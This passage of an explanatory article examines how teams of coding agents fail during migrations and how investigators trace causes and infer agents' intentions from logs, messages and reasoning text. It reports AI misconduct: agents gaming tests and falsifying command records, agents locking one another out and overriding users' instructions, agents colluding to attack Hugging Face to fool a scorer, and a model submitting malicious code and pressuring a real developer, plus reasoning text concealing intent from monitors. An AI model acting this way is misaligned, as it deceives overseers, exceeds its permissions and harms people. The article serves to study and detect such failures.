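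The Bun port also used a newer model than RepoMod-Bench, and Sumner knew the code well enough to correct the workflows when they went wrong. Nobody has measured how much each of these advantages contributed. It is also unknown how many companies had the same advantages and failed, so a success rate can't be calculated from the successful ports.

An experiment could separate the main explanations by comparing a single agent with an orchestrated team on the 12 largest programs in RepoMod-Bench, using the same current model and token budget for both. Half of the tests would stay hidden for scoring, and each setup would run several times with the other half and several times without it. If the single agent did as well as the team once it had tests to run, missing feedback would explain most of the low scores. If only the team finished the large programs, dividing the work and tracking what remained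 would matter more.

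## How do teams of coding agents fail, and how are the causes found?

Some ports in RepoMod-Bench scored badly because of a single mistake, and others because most of the program was missing. To prevent further failures, a team has to know what went wrong and where it began. This is harder when many agents work together, because the agent that wrote a faulty line may have been following another agent's mistake.

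### Wrong rules and lost instructions

If a rule in the rulebook is wrong, every agent that follows it makes the same mistake. For example, Python's `if discounts:` skips the code below it both when there is no list of discounts and when the list is empty. Suppose the rule is to translate this as `if discounts.is_some()`, which in Rust checks only that a list exists. The translated files all compile, but they run that code even when the list is empty. The Rust program then prints an invoice with a discounts heading and nothing under it, where the Python program would leave the section out.

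*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of 10,000 agent runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. A likely reason is that an agent may rely on a rule instead of reading the old code carefully, as it would have to without one. A large port still needs shared rules, so it makes sense to test them on a few files first, as Sumner did.

A correct instruction in the rulebook can also become wrong before it reaches the agent doing the work. Planners pass on tasks in short messages, and shortening a message can remove a condition. For example, "Move every file except those in `billing`, which another team is still editing" may become "move every file". Work left for a later stage may also never get done, as when one of Bun's agents expected a later phase to supply the size of a table.

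Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how well agents share what they know. Groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted between two options. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, which together pointed to the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

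These were not coding tasks, but a migration team faces the same problem when one agent finds something that contradicts the others' assumptions. This is another reason to record discoveries as rules instead of leaving them in messages.

### Clashes over shared files

Separate worktrees stop agents from overwriting one another's edits, as Bun's did, but they only postpone the clash until somebody merges the changes.

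Anthropic observed such clashes when it had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based computer game over 12 hours. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged only a small share. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked in the same files and still merged most of their work.

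Keeping agents in separate files works well while they translate a program, because each agent has its own file to translate. It works less well when they repair the finished program, because one fault may involve several files. Two changes can also be incompatible even if they merge without conflict. Suppose one agent changes a `wait` function to take milliseconds instead of seconds and updates all the existing calls, while another agent adds a new call, `wait(5)`, in a different file. In the merged program, the new call waits five milliseconds instead of five seconds. Each change passes its own tests, so only a test of the merged program can catch the error.

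### Unfinished work and test gaming

An agent may declare a port finished when parts of it are missing or only stubs, as in the C-to-Rust port of LTRE. The agent may have lost track of the work, or it may have assumed the task was done because the tests passed.

In test gaming, an agent makes a check pass without doing the work the check is meant to confirm. Early versions of Spotify's agent did this by commenting out failing tests. In a migration, an agent could also call the old program from the new one, write expected answers into the code, or loosen a comparison until it accepts everything.

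Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes current cheating rates in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* report these results across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
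| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The choice of model therefore matters a great deal. But even the low rates add up because, as Gray Swan points out, agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If a migration offers 100 independent opportunities, a model that takes 0.8% of them has a 55% chance of cheating at least once, and one that takes 4.1% has a 98% chance. Opportunities within a team are not independent, since some models copy cheats that their teammates got away with.

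The scenarios were not migrations, so the rates can't predict how many files in a particular port will contain a cheat. Most files give an agent no obvious reason to cheat, but a test that no correct translation can pass gives it a strong one. Gray Swan also explains that models often learn to cheat in training, where a reward for passing a check can teach them to pass it without doing the task. Removing bad tests before the migration starts removes some of the reasons to cheat, but doesn't undo what the models learned in training.

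### Three agents, one backend and three languages

All these failures can happen even when the agents on a team have compatible goals. Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions contradict one another, after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines. All three had instructions to migrate the same Python backend, which ran on a fourth machine, but each had a different target language. At the start, none had any information about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

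An agent that installed its own version would later find another language's version in its place. The agents of every model quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out of the machine and disguised their own software, growing more aggressive as the run went on.

Anthropic classed a run as a truce if all three agents agreed on how to end the conflict, such as by standing down. Otherwise, one agent won by force, all but one gave up, or nothing was settled. With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview usually reached some kind of settlement within two hours.

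The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was, because in some runs one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. A truce also didn't ensure that the backend ended up in the right language. In several runs, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions, although nobody had authorized them to choose a language this way.

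The underlying mistake was that a person had given three incompatible orders, and nothing in the setup established which had priority. Two departments of a large company could easily make the same mistake if each started migrating a shared service without telling the other. A central list of migrations in progress would help, as would letting only one migration install software on the service. In the experiment, the agents had enough control over the machine to shut one another out. If they had only been able to open pull requests, the backend's owner would have received three contradictory proposals and seen the conflict straight away.

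### What the MAST study found

The best-known attempt to classify such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Working with expert annotators, they analysed 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents in a run wrote and did. They sorted the failures they found into 14 modes in three categories:

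| Category | Examples of modes | How this might look in a migration |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating a step | An agent translates a file that is already finished |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input, or not asking about an unclear task | A worker ignores a reviewer's note about rounding |
| Task verification | Stopping early, or approving wrong output | The orchestrator ends the run while stubs remain |

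To test whether the definitions were clear, Cemri and colleagues measured how far the annotators agreed, using a score called Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no more than chance), which is high for such a subjective task.

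Cemri and colleagues then built a model judge to label traces automatically, and released a dataset of more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven multi-agent systems. The judge agreed with the experts 94% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. By these figures, chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. This is probably because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two labellers who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree.

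The dataset's models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so its rates for each type of failure are out of date. But verification failures were still common when *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to newer agents that fixed bugs in real code and could consult a stronger model. The agents often ignored the stronger model's advice if the surrounding system chose when to consult it.

Studying only failed runs can lead researchers to blame the wrong cause. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that agents running Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 59% of failed runs, but also in 71% of successful ones. Someone who read only the failed runs would probably have blamed the repetition, although it may just be how agents explore a problem. Cemri and colleagues had also noticed that verification failures often appeared in successful runs.

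A migration team may be able to learn its usual problems by reading 50 logs, though it would miss the rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types within 17 broader categories. A random sample of 50 runs was enough to find all the broader categories and about four-fifths of the detailed types, but finding nearly all the types took 2,000 runs. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) adds that failures within one fixed system tend to be few and recurring.

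### Signs of a hidden failure

Teams often can't wait for an error message before investigating. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, warns that runs with wrong results often finish without any error signal. Simple counts can reveal some of these failures cheaply. Suppose a team compares its test results before and after a port:

| | Old program | New program |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed | 1,190 | 1,120 |
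| Failed | 0 | 0 |
| Skipped | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,170 |

Neither version has any failures, so an agent could truthfully report that every test that ran had passed, even though 40 more tests were skipped and 30 have disappeared. The team should compare the tests by name, because an agent could keep the total the same by adding 30 trivial ones. It should also count the checks inside the tests, since a test can keep its name after all its checks are removed.

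A text search can find many stubs. Rust programmers mark unfinished functions with `todo!()` or `unimplemented!()`, and agents often leave comments such as "placeholder" or "for now". This stub has no such mark:

```rust
fn overdue_invoices(_today: Date) -> Vec<Invoice> {
    Vec::new()
}
```

It returns an empty list, so the program behaves as if every customer had paid. The underscore in `_today` is a clue, because it turns off the warning Rust's compiler normally gives when a function never uses an input. A script can list the functions that ignore inputs their originals used, along with any whose code has shrunk from, say, 40 lines to one. Some of these will be legitimate, but a person or another agent can check a short list.

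Searching the new code won't reveal what nobody translated, so the team needs a list of everything in the old program, including its functions, commands, settings and scheduled jobs. Each entry should point to its replacement or give a reason for dropping it. GitLab's engineers overlooked some of their rate-limit keys because they didn't keep a running count. At the end of Krieger's port, Anthropic compared every command's output with that of the Python original, which would expose missing commands as well as faulty ones.

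Repeating the tests on identical code exposes faults that depend on timing or chance. A fault that appears in one run out of ten has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs and a 90% chance in 22 runs. A team can also have new agents retranslate a sample of files. Where the two translations behave differently, either one agent made a mistake or the rulebook left something undecided. But repetition won't expose a wrong rule, because every agent will follow it the same way.

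A wrong rule shows up differently, as the same error in many files. The team can group the failures by the pattern of old code involved and compare how often each pattern fails. If 12 of the 15 files that use `if discounts:` fail, compared with 1% of other files, the rule for that pattern is almost certainly at fault.

Agents can also make the same mistake when no rule caused it. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name, `mvp-game-loop`, for their branch of the code. Agents running the same model with similar contexts tend to make similar choices, including bad ones, so a team that finds one unusual fault should search the whole codebase for others like it.

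### Searching the logs

Some failures are easier to see in the agents' logs than in the finished code. The UK's AI Security Institute had a model read the full record of each run in a series of tests and flag any action that broke the rules. Researchers refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheats people had found by hand. They still describe its counts as lower bounds because it can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, used a similar search and had people confirm each successful cheat it reported, which removes false alarms but doesn't find cheats the search missed.

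Model judges do better with narrow questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared them with human labellers on 200 records of coding agents' work. The judges agreed well with the labellers about whether an agent had read the right files or damaged its environment. They were worse at judging whether it had followed all its instructions, because that required tracking every action across a long log. A migration team should therefore start with specific questions, such as whether the agent edited any test file, before asking whether it followed all its instructions.

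Asking the agent itself is much less useful. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in one set of the institute's tests took forbidden shortcuts. When asked afterwards, they called this wrong less than half the time. An agent's final report can also be false without any sign of it in the text. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found research agents claiming results that their own code did not produce, and these false claims could be exposed only by comparing the reports with the agents' files.

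### Finding the agent and step responsible

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming a failed run on the last visible error, because a fault may begin far from where someone detects it.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a more precise definition of a failure's cause. An agent's action in a failed run is a decisive error if correcting that one action would have made the run succeed. In this hypothetical rerun, the steps before the action stay the same and the later steps adjust to the correction. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

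They used this definition to build a benchmark called Who&When. It has 184 logs of failed attempts to answer research questions, from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. The labelling took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before discussing them.

Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having a model find the cause. It could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once was best for finding the agent that made the mistake, and was right 53.5% of the time. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps,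 the accuracy of all the methods was close to zero.

These results are now old. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on part of the same benchmark. On the short logs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step 52.4% of the time. On the longer ones, Claude Opus 4.8 was best at finding the step (39.3%) and Opus 5 was best at finding the agent (82.1%). The long-log percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs, in which case a single log changes the score by 3.6 points. The improvement since 2025 is far larger than that, but the differences between the leading models are not.

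Much higher scores come from failures that researchers have created on purpose. *ReCast* (2026) explains how Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, does this. Its makers insert one error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails, so they know exactly which step caused the failure. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program to find the faulty step from the words in each part of the log. They tested it on these artificial failures and on natural ones:

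| Benchmark | Origin of the failures | Average steps or records per log | Right step found |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Who&When Pro | Inserted by researchers | 6 | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 27 | 27.1% |

The natural logs are more than four times as long, which explains part of the gap. A random guess would be right about 16% of the time on the artificial failures and 4% on the natural ones. Inserted errors may also stand out more than natural ones. The 27.1% figure is the better guide for a migration team, but even that may be too high, because a long migration can produce far longer logs. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) has collected 1,140 natural failures that average 156 steps.

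Diagnoses that are unreliable for single logs can still be useful when combined. When Zhang and colleagues added up GPT-4o's answers for one system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. Someone with logs from hundreds of failed migrations could similarly learn that most problems start with the planner.

### Tracing a fault through a short log

In this invented log, agents are porting a Python calendar to Rust. The calendar counts days from 1 January 2000, so earlier dates are negative numbers. It uses `midpoint` to find the day halfway between two others.

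| Step | Agent | Action |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Rule writer | Writes: "When dividing by a positive number, `//` becomes `div_euclid`. Use `/` only if the other number is never negative." |
| 2 | Planner | Tells the workers: "`//` becomes `/`." |
| 3 | Worker A | Translates `midpoint` using `/`. It compiles. |
| 4 | Reviewer | Compares the code with the planner's message and approves it. |
| 5 | Worker B | Translates the calendar, which calls `midpoint`. |
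| 6 | Tester | Reports that the calendar gives −3 for the days −3 and −4. It should give −4. |
| 7 | Worker B | Makes the calendar subtract one from every negative midpoint. The test passes. |
| 8 | Tester | Reports that the calendar now gives −4 for the days −4 and −2. It should give −3. The run ends in failure. |

The failure appears at step 8, in the calendar, and Worker B was the last agent to edit that file. Blaming Worker B would be understandable, because its repair at step 7 was bad. If it had corrected `midpoint` instead, the run would have succeeded, so step 7 is a decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

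The wrong number first appears earlier, in the output of `midpoint`, which Worker A wrote at step 3. Worker A was following the planner's message, which left out the condition in the rulebook. Step 2 is the cause, because if the planner had passed on the whole rule then, Worker A would probably have used `div_euclid` and avoided all the later trouble. The reviewer at step 4 could have stopped the fault, but had only the planner's message to compare the code with.

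Correcting step 7 fixes one calendar, but every other file that agents translated from the same message may still round the wrong way. Tracing the fault to that message requires a log of the exact instructions each agent received, as well as the code it wrote.

### Testing the explanation

So far, this explanation is only a plausible reading of the log. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading a finished record cannot establish a cause, because an event that preceded a failure may have had nothing to do with it. They object to MAST's labels for this reason. They want researchers instead to restore the run to an earlier point, change only the suspected cause, and let the agents continue.

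For the calendar, the team would restore the code and the agents' contexts to their state just before step 2. It would then continue the run several times with the planner's original short message and several times with the full rule, because agents vary between runs and one success would prove little. If nine out of ten runs succeeded with the full rule and only one out of ten with the short message, the short message would clearly be the cause of the failure. If eight out of ten succeeded with the short message, the original failure would have been mostly bad luck.

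Researchers have used a similar comparison to measure the harm from inherited code. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a benchmark called ChainSWE, in which agents fixed a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers gave them a correct copy of the code before each fix, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from the code left by earlier fixes. The inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures.

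Restoring a run exactly is hard because the saved state must include everything that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored several copies of each. The copies agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

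A restored run can easily omit details of the migration, such as the version of a library that the build downloads or the contents of a test database. The team should therefore first continue the restored run unchanged and check that it behaves like the original. If the team then confirms that the planner's message caused the failure, it can correct the message and translate the affected files again. It also has to remove Worker B's subtraction from the calendar, because the subtraction would make correct results from the new `midpoint` wrong.

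## What can agents' messages show about what the agents intended?

Replaying the calendar run could show that the planner's short message caused the fault, but not why the planner left out half of the rule. It may have shortened the rule carelessly, or it may have noticed that workers with the full rule took longer and dropped that half so that its tasks would finish on time. If the planner was careless, a simple remedy is to have planners copy rules word for word. If it dropped that half to look efficient, the team also has reason to doubt its other messages, including those that haven't caused trouble yet.

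An agent usually sends a message to get another agent to do something, and the message can work even if it is incomplete or false. Messages are still the obvious place to look for what an agent intended, because they are short and fairly close to ordinary language.

### Four records of one run

Suppose agents are porting a billing program. A person tells the planner to keep a nightly check that compares the new program's invoice totals with the old one's. The finished port has no such check, and the worker's last message doesn't mention it. The run leaves four kinds of record:

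| Record | What it contains here | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | The planner writes, "Keep checks that still apply." The worker later writes, "All checks pass." | Who told whom what, and in what order | Whether a message is true, and whether it changed what the recipient did |
| Reasoning text | The worker writes that the old totals will disappear after the switch, so comparing them is pointless | Which considerations the model wrote down before acting | Any influence it didn't write down |
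| Tool calls | The worker deletes the comparison, then runs the tests | Which commands ran, in what order, and what came back | The reason for them |
| Resulting code | There is no comparison | What the program does now | Who removed the check, and whether anyone meant to |

The messages and the code alone look like evidence of a cover-up, because a required check is missing and the worker didn't mention it. The other two records make an innocent explanation more likely. The requirement had become weaker before it reached the worker, and the worker deleted the check before running it, so it wasn't reacting to a failure. Its last message was also literally true, since every remaining check passed.

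Records of agents' messages and reasoning can be unreliable. An agent can sign a message with another agent's name unless the orchestrator, rather than the agent, records the sender. A log of sent messages doesn't prove that a message was still in the recipient's context when the recipient acted. Some AI developers give customers only a summary of the reasoning text.

The same puzzle arises in real migrations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes a migration at OpenAI in which a requirement weakened as one agent passed it to another, a safeguard was lost, and the agent in charge then denied removing it.

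### A test for intention

For a migration team's purposes, an agent intended a result if it acted because the action would bring about that result. To test this, the team has to find out what the agent would have done if the facts or incentives had been different.

The worker in the billing port may have deleted the nightly check to hide a fault in its totals, or because it thought the check had become pointless. These explanations lead to opposite predictions:

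| Change to the situation | If it was hiding a fault | If it thought the check was pointless |
|---|---|---|
| The worker knows that the new totals are right | It keeps the check | It deletes the check |
| The old totals will remain available | It deletes the check | It keeps the check |

The same test separates an intended result from a side effect. Deleting the check also shortened the nightly run, but the worker intended the shorter run only if it would have kept the check had it taken no time.

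Some people object to describing language models with words like "intended" and "hid". A model generates text one plausible word at a time, and it learned what is plausible largely from human writing. Text that reads like a plan or a confession may therefore only imitate one. The same model also behaves very differently under different instructions, so it isn't clear whose intention the messages would show.

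An agent's message "Sorry, I should have caught that" is no evidence of regret. But we can test claims about an agent's intentions without settling whether a model feels or wants anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs and aims to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. A team deciding whether to trust an agent's next report needs that kind of prediction.

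A thermostat also passes the test, because it would have left the heating off in a warmer room. But a thermostat responds to only one fact, and in only one way. An agent that was hiding a fault might weaken the check if it couldn't delete it, or leave the result out of its report if it couldn't weaken the check. The more of these substitutes an agent would use, the more useful the word "intended" becomes.

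The objection that there may be no stable intention to find is harder to answer. If the worker deletes the check under one wording of its instructions but keeps it under another with the same meaning, its behaviour depends on the wording and not on any purpose. The test can reveal this too, if someone runs it many times with several wordings.

### Public posts without reasoning text

Two investigations of OpenAI agents in 2026 show that how much we can learn about agents' intentions depends on which records survive. In the first, outsiders worked only from public posts. The site collusion.wiki collects about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on public websites, mostly on one little-used German-language wiki. The agents had to answer a series of questions by searching the web, sometimes with only about a minute for the later ones. They were meant to read the internet without writing to it.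 Many had questions that other agents had already answered, so they used the wiki to ask for answers and share results.

The posts are good evidence of what happened and when. The agents began by posting useful links on 24 May. On 16 June they started to coordinate in large numbers, and made about 13,000 edits over the next seven days. Many called themselves OpenAI agents, but anyone can choose a name, so even identifying them required other evidence. The researchers found that 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from the Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI uses, and that visitors from OpenAI's own internet addresses appeared on the wiki the day before the activity collapsed.

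The researchers acknowledge that the agents' reasoning text would be much better evidence of their motives and strategy than their messages. The researchers also couldn't establish whether the task was part of the agents' training or a test. They use "collude" to mean cooperating for an advantage in a way the developers didn't intend, which avoids any claim about what the agents understood. This is sensible because an agent that had lost track of the rule against posting would write the same request for answers as one that had considered the rule and decided to break it.

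The missing tool calls also limit what readers can confirm. In one exchange, an agent posted a way around a restriction, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that the method had worked. The posts show what the second agent claimed and when, but only its commands and their results could confirm that it had tried the method and succeeded.

### Transcripts with reasoning text

METR had much better access when it investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

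Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning text and actions. They could usually match a message to the transcript it came from and read what its author had written and done just before sending it. For a random sample of 100 messages, an AI system searching the transcripts found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and the probable author of six more.

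The account of the agents' motive has changed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI originally described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's reasons. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer (the program that decides whether an agent has passed) or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and only 21 as wanting to help other agents. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

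Those percentages are less reliable than they look, because the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent searching for records of earlier attempts might want an answer to copy or a clue about how the scorer worked. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both labels, so the split between 60% and 30% depends heavily on which reason the model rated as more important.

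The agents' behaviour is stronger evidence for the scorer explanation. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they kept looking for ways to fool the scorer. They had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Agents that only wanted the answers would have had little reason to keep looking.

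The agents were also mistaken, because OpenAI wasn't using such a check and would have accepted the answers. Their mistaken belief is the only good explanation for why an AI would attack a company for answers it already had, a question that had been open for months. A reader in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* pointed out that the benchmark's public code does contain a check of this kind, so the mistake was reasonable.

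The reasoning text is also strong evidence that the agents understood what they were allowed to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. At least one agent refused to join. A search of all the transcripts found that three to six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

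The evidence about concealment is more mixed. The agents often wrote about getting past automated checks, but rarely about hiding anything from people. However, at least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of commands, which an earlier search for deception had missed. All the falsified records the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and the agents wrote that they were trying to fool the scorer. Even so, a record of tool calls is only fully trustworthy if the agents can't alter the system that produces it.

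### What METR could not test

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of their analysis because there was far too much text for three people to read in six days. About 5% of the agents in the incident were running the same model. The investigators report that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive in submitting a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out.

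OpenAI also set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential information from the report. It let the investigators quote only 30 excerpts of reasoning text, and they had to paraphrase the rest. Some readers in the forum discussion concluded that the report shouldn't be called independent. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

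The most serious obstacle to judging intention is that nobody could rerun the agents. About 95% of them ran an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated, and the investigators had no access to it. The report calls its analyses experiments, but the investigators were searching and classifying existing records. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances and how training had produced their behaviour. Before the investigation began, METR had called for inquiries into such incidents to cover both the "motives" behind them and how those motives arose in training.

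The finding about motive is therefore a well-supported interpretation that nobody has tested. One test would be to restore some of the agents to a point just before they joined the attack and truthfully tell half of them that no scorer would read their transcripts. If the agents mainly wanted to get past the scorer, most of that half should submit the answers they already had and not attack Hugging Face.

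### Does reasoning text give the real causes?

METR's interpretation depends on the agents' reasoning text being a reasonable guide to what influenced them. Researchers can check this by introducing something that influences the agents' behavior and seeing whether the agents mention it in their reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint was probably the reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning text in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where it could score points by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but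 in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

An agent's silence about an influence is therefore only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a badly written test influenced an agent's code, and the agent doesn't mention the test in its reasoning text. If the agent would have mentioned a real influence only 25% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5), or about 43%. An open statement such as "I'll return 6 because the test expects it" is much stronger evidence of influence, particularly if the agent then does so.

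The 2025 figures probably understate how much a long transcript reveals. A model can follow a hint without writing about it, but it can hardly organise days of work with other agents without writing about that work. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack are full of open discussion of cheating. Chen and colleagues also tested models that are now several generations old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models.

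How a developer trains a model can also affect whether its reasoning text reveals its intent. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that one model could detect cheating by reading another's reasoning text. But when OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts" in that text, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning text, which makes the transcripts they read better evidence than they would otherwise be. A separate search found no agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning text.

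### Saying one thing and doing another

Asking an agent questions is an unreliable way to fill gaps in its reasoning text. The AI Security Institute published further evidence of this in October 2026. In a security test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure someone into accepting it.

In the follow-up experiment, described in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. The model agreed that it would be, but attacked anyway when left to continue. The researchers then changed the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate didn't fall.

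A contradiction like this can arise without the model lying when it answered. The question drew its attention to the harm, and perhaps nothing in the task did. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the model almost never considered the possible harm while carrying out the attack. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the question mid-task and letting the same run continue. If the attacks became much rarer, inattention would explain much of the mismatch.

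The institute gives a less charitable explanation, which it calls motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often justified continuing by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated, and it never made the opposite mistake of treating simulated targets as real. Honest confusion should produce some errors in each direction. This argument is persuasive only if the model had enough opportunities to make the opposite mistake, and the news reports don't include that number. Whatever its cause, such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it by making a harmful act look harmless.

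Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The original attack was therefore not a fluke, at least from that point on. The figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would reach that point in a new run.

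### When a model suspects a test

A model's messages are harder to interpret when it suspects it is being tested. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning text in which the model judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". But the model still seems to have decided that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise.

If the model really believed the developers were part of the exercise, it may not have intended to harm a real person, even though it meant to deceive whoever reviewed its code. But it might have adopted that belief because the belief let it continue the attack. Telling the model that the target is real doesn't establish what it intended, because a model that suspects a test can treat the statement as part of the test. The attack rate may have stayed the same because the model didn't believe the statement,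 or because a real target made no difference to it.

An agent's good behaviour is ambiguous. Suppose a migration team plants a test that no correct translation can pass, and the agent reports it instead of cheating. The agent may always report such tests, or it may have reported this one only because it recognised a trap. A test based on an actual fault from an earlier migration would be more convincing than an artificial one. The team could also compare runs in which the agent mentioned being tested with runs in which it didn't, although an agent may not write down its suspicions.

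The AI Security Institute asked people to interpret the July incident with caution, partly because of how it had designed the evaluation. The companies' usual filters for dangerous requests were also switched off. Coding agents in ordinary migrations work under different conditions, so the attack rates are weak evidence of how often they would do something comparable.

### How little one message proves

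In the billing port, the worker wrote "All checks pass" after deleting a required check. Suppose that, before reading the message, the team thinks there is a 5% chance that the worker was deliberately concealing the deletion and a 95% chance that it had misread its instructions. Suppose also that a worker concealing the deletion would send such a message 90% of the time, and that one that had misread its instructions would send it 60% of the time, because it would see nothing to report.

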